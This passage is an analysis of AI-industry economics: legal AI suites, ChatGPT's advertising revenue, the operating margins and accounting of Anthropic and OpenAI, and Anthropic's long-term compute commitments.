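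However, specialists have fewer alternatives than they did in the spring. Google launched a legal suite in August, OpenAI in September and Microsoft in October, and Ambrogi finds that all four suites take essentially the same approach. Spellbook's new supplier therefore also competes with it for lawyers, and Microsoft now offers contract review inside the program where Spellbook's customers work. A specialist that wants a supplier with no legal product may have to use an open model.

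That helps explain why so many specialists have become partners instead. Harvey and Legora both supply plugins for Microsoft's suite and can build on Astra for Law, which OpenAI launched with 26 plugins from legal-software vendors (Ambrogi, 2026, *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal*). LawFuel's headline is "The AI Labs Get the Rent", meaning that whichever specialist wins will have to buy tokens from a model provider.

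Spellbook's departure can't have cost Anthropic much. A similar reaction from one of its five largest customers would be more serious.

### Who keeps the customer

The case for suites is that they make it more expensive for customers to leave. A law firm that has built its templates, approved clauses and review procedures into one product would have to rebuild them in another and retrain its staff. If the switch takes each of 100 lawyers five hours, and an hour of their time is worth $200, it costs the firm $100,000. If the lawyers use $60,000 of tokens a year, a rival that charges half as much would save the firm $30,000 a year, so the switch would take more than three years to pay for itself.

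The same firm would switch quickly for a better product. If the rival's model saves each lawyer one extra hour a month, the gain is worth $240,000 a year, and the firm recovers its switching costs in five months. So a suite may protect a developer against rivals' price cuts, but it offers much less protection against a clearly better model.

The way developers build suites also limits their ability to keep customers. Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* states that its legal connections and plugins use open protocols, so firms can adapt them. This makes the product more attractive but also makes parts of it easier to move. Law firms' document systems, such as iManage, connect to OpenAI's and Microsoft's suites, so a firm can change its AI supplier without moving its files.

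Supporters of specialist firms argue that a general product can't match tools designed for one job. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* quotes Tommie Tavares-Ferreira of Lawtrades, a legal-staffing company, who called Claude's legal package a "clear win" for in-house teams short of money but added, "A Swiss army knife is great until you need to slice a steak." OpenAI's head of legal products has warned against believing that any one company, even a frontier developer, can do everything, according to Líder Legal.

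Specialists also have the advantage that they can change models. When a new release from OpenAI is better at reading contracts than Claude, a specialist can switch within days and its customers may never notice. A law firm that bought Anthropic's suite has to wait for Anthropic to catch up or go through the switch itself. But a specialist has to charge enough to cover its staff as well as the tokens, and small firms may decide the difference isn't worth paying for.

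Small firms and in-house teams will most likely use the suites, while large firms keep paying specialists. Anthropic and OpenAI would sell tokens to both the suite users and the specialists. A small firm pays list prices and rarely reconsiders its choice, but a large specialist negotiates discounts and can send its work to whichever model is cheapest that month.

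## Judging advertising revenue

OpenAI hopes to use advertising to earn money from the large majority of ChatGPT users who pay nothing. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in early December that investors ask most about trust and about how the company will make money, according to 中财网's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026). So far the sums are small. Before the holiday season, advertising had a run rate of about $2 billion, or 4% of OpenAI's total of roughly $50 billion. The calculation is

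annual advertising revenue = users × advertisements shown to each user in a year × average price per advertisement

OpenAI publishes its number of users, and the press reports some advertising prices. The number of advertisements has to be worked out from the other figures.

### How an advertisement reaches a user

When someone on ChatGPT's free plan asks for recipes, a labelled advertisement for a meal kit may appear below the answer. Only users of the free plan and Go, a low-cost subscription, see advertisements, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI shows none to accounts it believes belong to under-18s, and none beside conversations about health or politics. Free users can turn advertisements off, but then they get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. OpenAI is also testing advertisements that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

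*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that works out what the user wants over several turns of the conversation, holds an auction and places the winning advertisement. OpenAI says that this system is separate from the chat model and does not influence ChatGPT's answers, but outsiders can't easily check this. OpenAI also says that advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks, and never see conversations. When testing began, OpenAI said it would put the most relevant advertisement first, but it has since changed the rules slightly to consider advertisers' bids as well.

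Advertisers at first paid a price per thousand views. In most campaigns, they now pay per click or let OpenAI's system aim for a result such as a purchase, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Multiplying a click price by the share of viewers who click converts it to a price per view for use in the formula. If an advertiser pays $3 a click and one viewer in 200 clicks, each view brings in 1.5 cents, or $15 per thousand views. A high bid for an irrelevant advertisement earns OpenAI very little, because hardly anybody clicks.

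### From one country to more than sixty

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 11 August it had launched them in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). In May it opened a self-service system for small businesses, and by the end of August it had tens of thousands of advertisers. OpenAI said in August that ads were running in "over 40" countries, though EconoTimes put the number at 89. OpenAI's list had reached 63 countries by 24 September, according to Rijo's *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (2026).

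The run rate passed $1 billion in August, or about $83 million a month, and had doubled by November. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Friar said the $3 billion rate announced after Cyber Monday was based on that day alone and warned against treating it as the new normal.

The price of ChatGPT advertisements fell while revenue from them grew. An advertiser paid $60 per thousand views at first and $25 only weeks later, according to *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026). At the lower price, OpenAI has to show 2.4 times as many advertisements to earn the same amount. Some of the fall was to be expected, since early buyers often pay extra for novelty, and a seller with many more advertisements to place has to find buyers who will pay less. Still, after such a fall, multiplying the early price by a billion users would not give a reliable estimate of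 revenue.

### One dollar per user, compared with $56 at Meta

In August OpenAI had just over a billion weekly users and $1 billion of annualized advertising revenue, or about a dollar a year per user. By November it was earning about two dollars a year per user.

Meta reported about $196 billion of advertising revenue for 2025 and about 3.5 billion daily users across Facebook, Instagram and its other apps, or about $56 per daily user. Google's search advertising brought in about $225 billion that year. Google doesn't publish its total number of users, but if 5 billion people use its search engine, it earned about $45 from each.

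The table applies these levels to a billion ChatGPT users. The last column assumes a price of $25 per thousand advertisement views, or 2.5 cents per view.

| Level | Revenue per user per year | OpenAI's annual advertising revenue | Advertisements per user per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | $1 | $1 billion | 0.8 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $2 | $2 billion | 1.5 |
| A tenth of Google's | $4.50 | $4.5 billion | 3.5 |
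| A tenth of Meta's | $5.60 | $5.6 billion | 4.3 |
| Half of Google's | $22.50 | $22.5 billion | 17 |
| Half of Meta's | $28 | $28 billion | 22 |

A tenth of either company's level looks easily achievable, but it would add only $2.5–3.6 billion to what OpenAI earned in November, at most 7% of its total run rate. Half of Meta's level would add $26 billion, increasing the total by about half.

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Meta counts people who use its apps every day and OpenAI counts anyone who opens ChatGPT in a week. Someone who visits once a week sees fewer advertisements.

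Revenue per user also varies widely between countries, which an average doesn't show. In the fourth quarter of 2023, the last for which Meta published regional figures, Facebook earned $68.44 per user in the United States and Canada and $5.52 per user in Asia-Pacific. OpenAI started in the richest advertising market, so each new country will probably add less revenue per user than the first one did. It doesn't yet personalise advertisements in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, which may lower advertising prices there.

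### Users who state what they want

The best argument for a high figure is that people tell ChatGPT what they are trying to do. A user may write that they need a hotel in Lisbon for four people in May, near a beach, for under $200 a night, whereas a Facebook user looking at a friend's holiday photos may or may not want to travel. An advertiser who knows this much can expect more of the people who see its ad to buy, so it should be willing to pay more to show the ad.

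OpenAI supports this with two results. One online shop earned three dollars of sales for each dollar it spent on advertisements over 28 days, and a technology partner found that more than 80% of the visitors its advertisements brought from ChatGPT were new customers. OpenAI chose these examples, and the first counts sales rather than profit. If the shop keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, three dollars of sales leave it $1.20, a gain of 20 cents on each dollar of advertising. If it keeps less than a third, it loses money on the advertisements. Some of those customers would have bought from the shop without seeing them.

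Days before OpenAI announced its first billion, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they saw no results from ChatGPT advertisements, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). An agency can compare ChatGPT with years of its own results from Google and Meta, and it has little reason to move money to ChatGPT if the advertisements do worse there. OpenAI has responded with lower prices, new tools and staff hired from Meta, according to The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices*.

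### Few questions are about shopping

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues, some of them OpenAI economists, found that only about 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned products to buy. In July 2025, 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. The average user therefore sent a message about products to buy roughly once every two weeks.

At $25 per thousand views, even the August revenue implies more advertisements than that. Reaching half of Meta's level would take about 40 advertisements for every shopping question. The 2% figure is too strict as a limit, because somebody who asks about a leaking roof or a trip to Japan may be about to spend a lot, even if they don't name a product. But much of what people do with ChatGPT, such as rewriting an email or checking homework, gives an advertiser no more information than a page of holiday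 photos. OpenAI would have to accept lower prices for advertisements in those conversations, or use what it knows from the user's past chats.

The other difference from a search engine is that each answer takes a good deal of computing. At 26 messages a week, $2 a year comes to about 0.15 cents per message. OpenAI has to pay for every answer out of this amount, whether or not an advertisement appears below it.

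### What advertisements do to trust

OpenAI reported in March that the test had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed the advertisements. In August it said its trust measures had "remained strong". It gave no figures either time. The low dismissal rate is also hard to interpret, since people who ignore an advertisement don't dismiss it either. The results come from a period when the average user probably saw about one advertisement a week or fewer, so they are weak evidence of how people would react to three a day.

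An independent experiment gives more reason for concern, although it tested a different design. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use chatbots, some of which worked personalised advertisements into their answers. Participants often failed to notice the advertisements, and they rated answers with unlabelled ones more highly. When told about the advertisements, they found the practice manipulative and the chatbot less trustworthy. OpenAI says it keeps advertisements out of answers, and the experiment suggests that the company would lose a lot of trust if users came to believe that answers contained them.

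A loss of trust could cost OpenAI more than advertising brings in. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, so one subscriber pays as much in a year as advertisers pay for 120 free users at the November rate. If advertisements stopped just one in every 120 free users from subscribing, they would earn OpenAI nothing overall. Advertisements could also increase subscriptions, since Plus has none and some people will pay to avoid them. OpenAI could easily find out which effect is larger by running a trial that compares randomly chosen groups of users with and without advertisements.

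OpenAI's published principles put user trust ahead of revenue. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026), the company now wants its employees to focus on short-term revenue instead of adding users. The quickest way to raise advertising revenue is to show more ads, and any damage to trust might not appear until after the company has gone public.

### A forecast of $100 billion

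In April 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030. OpenAI will almost certainly miss the 2026 figure. Even if it earned $83 million in every month from February to August and then $250 million a month, the Cyber Monday pace, from September to December, the total would be only $1.6 billion. The real total is probably below $1 billion, because the business started from nothing in February and reached $83 million a month only in August.

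A company can miss its first-year forecast because it started slowly and still catch up later. The 2030 forecast is much more demanding because revenue would have to grow from $2 billion to $100 billion in four years, multiplying by more than two and a half every year. OpenAI would need $100 from each of today's billion users, nearly twice what Meta earns per user, or $40 from each if it had 2.5 billion users.

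Facebook's history gives some idea of how long that might take. It earned about $5 per monthly user in 2011 and about $29 in 2019, so it needed eight years to get from roughly a tenth of Meta's current level to half of it. Battelle, who wrote a history of Google's rise, thinks OpenAI is hoping to repeat that rise but doubts that its situation is really the same (*Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, 2026). OpenAI does have some advantages over the young Facebook, since it started with a billion users and its advertisers already knew how to buy online advertising. Reaching $1 billion in under 200 days was very fast. But those advantages also make the early growth a poor guide to later years, because OpenAI can launch advertising in the American market only once.

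A tenth to a quarter of Meta's level by 2030 seems a more plausible assumption. That would be $6 billion to $14 billion with today's users, and twice that if their number doubled. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI describes its advertising business as "scaling rapidly". The business is growing quickly, but it was too small to make up for slow growth elsewhere, so OpenAI's total run rate stayed at about $50 billion from September to November.

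### Anthropic's pledge

On 4 February 2026, five days before OpenAI's test began, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising. Its first Super Bowl commercials, which aired that weekend, targeted OpenAI's plans, according to Rijo.

Anthropic's promise to keep advertisements out of Claude costs it very little at present. If Claude had 100 million free users and earned $2 a year from each, advertising would bring in $200 million, or 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Even at half of Meta's revenue per user, it would bring in $2.8 billion, or about 4%. The promise may well earn more than advertising would if it reassures a law firm or a bank that nobody is paying to influence what Claude recommends, though OpenAI's business accounts have no advertisements either.

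Without advertising, Anthropic has fewer ways to earn money if businesses cut their spending. It already depends heavily on large customers, and it can earn nothing from consumers who won't subscribe. OpenAI sells advertising, but for now it depends on businesses almost as much as it would without it. If businesses supply half of its $50 billion in revenue, raising advertising to a tenth of Meta's level would reduce their share only to about 47%. Raising it to half of Meta's level would reduce their share to a third. Advertisers are businesses too, and in a recession many of them would cut their marketing and software budgets in the same quarter.

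Either company could change its position on advertising. Altman called advertising a "last resort" in 2024, and OpenAI was testing it less than two years later. Anthropic would find a reversal harder to explain after its Super Bowl campaign, and it would have much less to gain because it has far fewer free users than ChatGPT.

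## Working out the profit left after computing costs

For the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic reported a net loss of $104.0 billion, an operating loss of $1.3 billion and, on its own adjusted measure, a profit of $4.1 billion. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash. These figures differ in which costs are subtracted from revenue, so a fair comparison of two AI companies has to use the same measure for both.

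### Down the income statement

An income statement starts with revenue and subtracts one kind of cost after another. The table shows this for an invented developer with $100 of revenue.

| Line | Amount | Left after this line |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $100 |
| Computing for paying customers | −$30 | $70 |
| Computing for free users | −$15 | $55 |
| Computing for training and research | −$35 | $20 |
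| Staff, marketing and offices, paid in cash | −$20 | $0 |
| Staff pay in shares | −$10 | −$10 |
| Revaluation of convertible notes | −$200 | −$210 |

This developer's gross margin, after the direct cost of serving customers, is 70% if it counts the cost of serving free users as marketing and 55% if it counts it as a direct cost. Counting it as marketing can be justified because some free users later subscribe, so answering their questions is a bit like handing out samples. But once a company shows free users advertisements, as OpenAI does, their questions produce revenue and the cost of answering them is a direct cost.

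AI companies usually leave the cost of training out of gross margin. They record it under research and development because they train a model once, however many customers use it. If this developer counted training as a direct cost, its gross margin would be 20%.

The operating margin, which is measured after all running costs, is −10% whichever cost category the company uses for free users and training, so it is a better basis for comparison. Many companies also publish an adjusted operating margin that excludes pay in shares. In this example, the adjusted margin would be zero. The net loss also includes interest, tax and financial revaluations, which can be far larger than all the items above them on the income statement.

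### Anthropic's computing bill

Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Its revenue was 1.72 times that amount, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls this ratio compute efficiency. The ratio was 0.69 at the end of 2025, when computing cost the company more than its customers paid. The table below combines the ratios with the totals in Sacra's profile.

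| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Other running costs | Operating result | Revenue per $1 of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $3.0 billion | −$1.7 billion | $1.40 |
| Q2 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $5.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.08 |
| Q3 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $7.7 billion | −$0.6 billion | $1.72 |

Anthropic blames the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute that it bought under short-term contracts. According to the amended prospectus, which Rijo quotes, this compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. The company doesn't say how much more, but the ratio of revenue to compute spending can be used to estimate how large the difference would have to be. To keep revenue at 2.08 times compute, Anthropic could have spent only $8.15 billion, $1.7 billion less than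 it did. Short-term capacity would have to cost about 50% more than long-term capacity to explain all of that excess, but price cuts explain some of it. Adding back the $600 million in revenue lost to price cuts raises the ratio from 1.72 to 1.78 and lowers the required premium to about 40%. That premium is believable for a company buying in a hurry, so Anthropic's explanation is fairly plausible.

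Anthropic usually orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) compares it to an airline that has to pay for its aircraft whether or not the seats are full. In the second quarter, revenue rose 144% and compute costs only 64%, and Anthropic made its first operating profit. In the third, revenue rose 47% and compute costs 77%. This reversal was not necessarily an accident, since Anthropic has to order capacity before it knows what demand will be. A developer can lose a quarter's profit by ordering too little and having to buy expensive capacity at short notice, or by ordering too much and paying for idle machines.

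The compute ratio gives only a rough lower limit on Anthropic's gross margin, because the $9.86 billion in compute costs also covers training and research. After all compute costs, 42% of third-quarter revenue was left. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud companies' marketplaces, and if those companies keep 16% of it, they take about 7% of total revenue. Unless there are other large direct costs, Anthropic's gross margin was therefore at least 35%, and probably much higher.

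Anthropic's margin on serving customers depends on how it divides its computing between customers and research. The headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* puts the company's margin at 85%, which can't be the margin after all computing costs. If it counts only the cost of serving customers, Anthropic would have spent about $2.5 billion on serving them in the third quarter, a quarter of its computing bill, and most of the remaining $7.3 billion on training and research. Strauss and O'Reilly want regulators to make AI companies publish their costs per token, as oil companies must publish their average cost per barrel. That would show how much of the computing bill comes from serving customers.

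### What the adjusted margin leaves out

Anthropic's adjusted operating profit was about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, a margin of 15%, down from 19% in the second. Without the adjustment, it had an operating loss of $567 million. The adjustment excludes about $3.1 billion of costs, made up of staff pay in shares, non-cash donations to charity and legal settlements, according to 第一财经's *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026). The adjusted profit still counts the cost of the expensive short-term compute.

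The largest item in the quarter was $2.0 billion for a programme in which Anthropic matches its employees' charitable donations with company shares. This may not recur on the same scale, so there is a good case for excluding it. With that adjustment alone, the operating loss becomes a profit of $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue.

Leaving share pay out of costs is harder to justify. If Anthropic stopped granting shares, it would have to pay its researchers more cash or lose them. The diluted count of about 18 billion shares includes the awards that employees hold now, but not those the company will grant in future years, so an estimate of long-run profits should treat share pay as a cost.

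Mowshowitz cites an earlier Bloomberg report that put the adjusted margin at 11%. Third-quarter revenue was then reported as $16.8 billion, which implies an adjusted profit of about $1.8 billion, roughly $700 million less than the 15% margin implies. The later revenue figure is only about $160 million higher, so it explains little of the gap. Either Anthropic's costs turned out lower once it finished its accounts, or the two margins exclude different items. The 15% is the better figure because it comes from the prospectus, although the third-quarter accounts are unaudited.

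### How a rising valuation produced a $104 billion loss

Most of Anthropic's net loss comes from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion and promises to repay it with 10 million shares, worth $100 each at the time. If the price rises to $500, the company owes its lenders shares worth $5 billion. Accounting rules require it to record the extra $4 billion as a loss, even though it hasn't paid out any money.

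The company's reported losses therefore grow when its valuation rises. Anthropic's valuation rose steeply in 2026, and the company recorded $94.3 billion of losses on convertible notes and similar contracts in the first nine months of the year. The rest of the net loss breaks down roughly as follows.

| First nine months of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | −$1.3 billion |
| Interest earned on cash and investments | $2.4 billion |
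| Revaluations | −$94.3 billion |
| Other items, net | −$10.8 billion |
| Net loss | −$104.0 billion |

The last item before the total is the amount needed to reach the reported loss. It is large, but nearly all of it falls below the operating line, so it is a poor guide to the cost of running the business.

In these entries, "the investor's gain is the issuer's charge," as Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts it. Amazon, which had invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic's notes, recorded a $12.3 billion gain in the first quarter of 2026, mainly from its Anthropic holdings.

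The notes leave other shareholders with a smaller part of the company than they would own if Anthropic had used ordinary debt. The fully diluted share count already includes the new shares, so an investor who also subtracted the $94 billion from Anthropic's value would count the dilution twice. Once the notes have become shares, the company no longer has to revalue them, so losses of this kind should mostly disappear.

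Anthropic's 2025 net loss of about $42 billion looks similar, but more of it came from running the business. The company's operating loss was more than $8 billion that year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). The other $34 billion or so probably came mostly from revaluations, since investors tripled their valuation of the company between March and September. The operating loss was still alarming for a company with $4.6 billion of revenue, which spent about $7.3 billion on computing alone.

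### Is Anthropic profitable?

Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year, although its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash. Mowshowitz pointed to that cash when he wrote in late October that "Anthropic is profitable". The third-quarter results, published a few days later, took the operating loss for the nine months to $1.26 billion. Of those three quarters, only the second had an operating profit.

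The cash figures support Mowshowitz's view, and they continued to improve. Operating cash flow, the cash a company receives from its business minus the cash it pays to run it, reached $6.6 billion after nine months. Two items explain most of the gap between this figure and the operating loss. Adding back the costs that the adjusted measure leaves out turns the loss into a profit of $4.1 billion, and interest adds $2.4 billion, for a total of $6.5 billion. Timing differences, such as customers paying in advance, apparently almost cancelled out.

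More than a third of the $6.6 billion was therefore interest on money from investors, which will shrink as Anthropic spends that money. The remaining $4.2 billion came from the business itself, and was higher because Anthropic pays some of its staff costs and donations in shares. Equipment purchases took little of it. They came to $482 million in the first half, which left $3.45 billion of free cash flow.

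So Anthropic does not depend on new investment to pay its current bills, which matters a great deal for its survival. Mowshowitz notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had only ever used up about $10 billion. But shareholders also have to count the shares the company gives its staff as a cost when working out profit. On that measure, Anthropic fell slightly short of breaking even in the first nine months.

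Operating profit and operating cash flow will soon be less reliable guides, because Anthropic is starting to lease equipment directly instead of buying computing as a service. Accounting rules treat such leases more like purchases, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. Suppose some capacity costs $100 million a year for five years. If Anthropic buys it as a service, it records a running cost of $100 million a year. If it leases the machines at an interest rate of 8%, and the lease counts as a purchase, it records about $80 million a year for the machines, plus $32 million of interest in the first year. Interest doesn't count as an operating cost, so operating costs fall by a fifth although the company pays the same amount. About two-thirds of the first year's payment also drops out of operating cash flow, because it counts as repaying debt.

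### OpenAI's 2025 accounts

OpenAI hasn't published its accounts, but the blogger Ed Zitron obtained audited ones and the Financial Times verified them. The figures below come from Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
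| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |
| Gross margin | 28% | 43% |
| Operating margin | −237% | −160% |

Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, warned against relying too much on leaked numbers. However, two organisations have seen the documents, and OpenAI's 2026 results are consistent with them.

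OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it earned in 2025. More than half of this spending went to research and development, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, which Zitron thinks was mostly for training models.

Reports of OpenAI's net loss range from $38.5 billion to $60.4 billion. The larger figure is the whole loss, including $41.55 billion of revaluations. Before OpenAI became a for-profit company, its investors held interests that could convert into shares, and OpenAI, like Anthropic, had to record the rising value of those interests as a loss. The smaller figure excludes the part of the loss attributed to outside holders. Neither is much use for judging the business, so the operating loss of $20.92 billion is the figure to compare with Anthropic's $8 billion.

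Estimates of OpenAI's gross margin differ almost as widely. The accounts give 43% for 2025. Sacra gives 33%, with $8.4 billion spent on inference (running a trained model to answer requests). That is more than OpenAI's entire cost of revenue in the accounts, so Sacra must be counting some computing that the accounts put elsewhere. Muppidi's *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* reports a "compute margin" of about 70% in October 2025, up from 35% in January 2024. This margin subtracts only the cost of running models for paying users. The increase is useful evidence that OpenAI spends a smaller share of what these users pay on serving them, but OpenAI must also cover the cost of serving hundreds of millions of free users.

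People disagree about where OpenAI records the cost of serving those free users. In a comment thread on the newsletter Obsolete, one participant claims that OpenAI includes it in cost of revenue, while another suspects that some of it goes into marketing. OpenAI recorded about $6.0 billion of its payments to Microsoft, its main computing supplier that year, as cost of revenue and only $527 million as sales and marketing. Unless OpenAI served most of its free users from other companies' data centres, it probably included most of their cost in cost of revenue. Its 43% margin would then be a stricter measure than many of the margins that AI companies quote.

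### OpenAI's losses in 2026

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third. Revenue grew faster than the loss, so the adjusted operating margin improved from −150% to −109%. The third-quarter loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock compensation, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). If that is the only exclusion, OpenAI's full operating loss for the quarter was $13.5 billion.

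| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | $2.5 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Adjusted margin | 15% | −109% |
| Operating result including share pay | −$0.6 billion | −$13.5 billion |
| Operating margin | −3% | about −135% |

The difference in how the two companies record sales through resellers can't explain a gap this wide. If Anthropic reported these sales net, its adjusted margin would rise by about a percentage point.

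The improvement in OpenAI's margin is less encouraging than it looks. Between the two quarters, revenue rose by $3.3 billion and costs excluding share-based pay rose by $4.1 billion, or $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. If revenue kept growing by 49% a quarter and costs by 24%, OpenAI would reach adjusted break-even in a little over a year. But revenue would have to increase roughly fivefold in that time, and in the second quarter it had grown by only 18%.

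### Is training an investment or a running cost?

OpenAI's defenders can reply that it loses money because it spends revenue from current models on building future ones. On this view, a developer should judge each model like a new factory, by whether it eventually earns back what it cost to build. Sceptics answer that a factory lasts for decades, while a model loses most of its value as soon as somebody releases a better one. The developer then has to train another just to keep its customers, so sceptics count training as a running cost, like electricity.

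Suppose a developer trains one model a year and sells it during the following year. Each model costs three times as much to train as the last, and brings in twice its training cost after the expense of serving customers.

| Year | Earned by the current model | Spent on training the next one | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $3 billion | −$1 billion |
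| 3 | $6 billion | $9 billion | −$3 billion |
| 4 | $18 billion | $27 billion | −$9 billion |

The first model makes a profit of $1 billion over its life, the second $3 billion and the third $9 billion. Yet the company loses more money every year. Ordinary accounts show these losses because they record the cost of training when the company pays it.

The two methods give the same profit once training costs stop rising. If the developer spends $9 billion in year 4 instead of $27 billion, and each later model still earns $18 billion, it makes $9 billion a year by either method. So the investment view holds only if training budgets eventually level off and models keep earning after that.

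The second condition would not hold if a model sold for only a short time. If a rival releases a better model halfway through year 4 and takes the remaining sales, the third model earns $9 billion, barely enough to cover its training cost. The developer could stop training to save money, but it would then have nothing to sell the following year.

The evidence on how long models earn revenue favours the sceptics. Models less than six months old generated more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A model with a short life can still be profitable if it sells well enough in that time, but a developer can't skip a generation. So the training needed to keep up with rivals, at least, is a permanent cost. Only spending beyond that resembles an investment, and outsiders can't see how much falls into each category.

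OpenAI made an operating loss in 2025 under each of three ways of counting research spending. Replacing that year's research spending with the $7.81 billion spent in 2024, on the theory that the earlier research produced the models on sale, reduces the loss from $20.9 billion to $9.5 billion. Leaving out research altogether still leaves a loss of $1.7 billion. Revenue from existing products therefore didn't cover the cost of serving customers, marketing and administration, and contributed nothing towards the cost of earlier or later models, although some of the marketing was presumably meant to win customers for later years.

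Whether Anthropic made a profit in the third quarter depends on which quarter's training costs are counted. Epoch AI, a research group, assumes in one estimate that 40% of a developer's compute goes to inference. If Anthropic split its compute the same way, it spent $5.9 billion on training and research in the third quarter and $3.3 billion in the second. Replacing the third quarter's training and research costs with the second quarter's turns the $567 million operating loss into a profit of about $2.0 billion. That profit depends on a guess about the split and on training costs continuing to rise, because the replacement makes no difference if costs are the same in both quarters.

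## Setting revenue against spending commitments and finance

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, a rate of about $39 billion a year. Its signed contracts commit it to paying $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and $900.9 billion in total by 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nearly all of this is for compute and the infrastructure around it, and much of it is payable even if customers use less than Anthropic expects.

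### Why developers sign so far ahead

AI developers have to order computing capacity early because a large data centre needs a site, a grid connection, permits and many thousands of chips, and the companies that build it want a tenant before they spend the money. At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it ordered too little and could be unable to pay if it ordered too much. He said the company plans for growth near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, which it expects to exceed about nine times in ten.

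Suppose a developer commits to buying $50 billion of compute a year, has $30 billion of other costs and expects $86 billion of revenue, which would leave a profit of $6 billion. If revenue comes in 30% lower, at about $60 billion, and it can't cut its other costs, it loses about $20 billion. It could train new models on the idle machines or cut prices to attract more work, but neither is certain to bring in enough money in time.

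### Which contracts can be cancelled

Anthropic's agreements with the three big cloud companies are purchase commitments with minimum payments. If Anthropic commits to buy $10 billion worth of services from Google and buys only $8 billion worth, it generally still owes the other $2 billion. The table uses terms from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), except for the Google total, which is a later figure from Rijo.

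| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | A serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

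Anthropic's minimum commitments to three cloud providers add up to $276.2 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) points out that Anthropic pays as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so a late data centre also delays payment.

The SpaceX agreements are much easier to leave. In June, Anthropic was due to pay $1.25 billion a month. By October the companies had expanded the deal, and Anthropic is due to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the first agreement becomes cancellable in January 2027 and the second in March. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would be out of both by the end of May. It would then have paid SpaceX less than $25 billion from October onwards, about a fifth of the headline figure.

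SpaceX has the same right to cancel. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. If SpaceX took the capacity back for its own models next spring, many of Anthropic's replacements would not be ready. So the exit clause that protects Anthropic if demand is weak could also leave it short of capacity if demand is strong.

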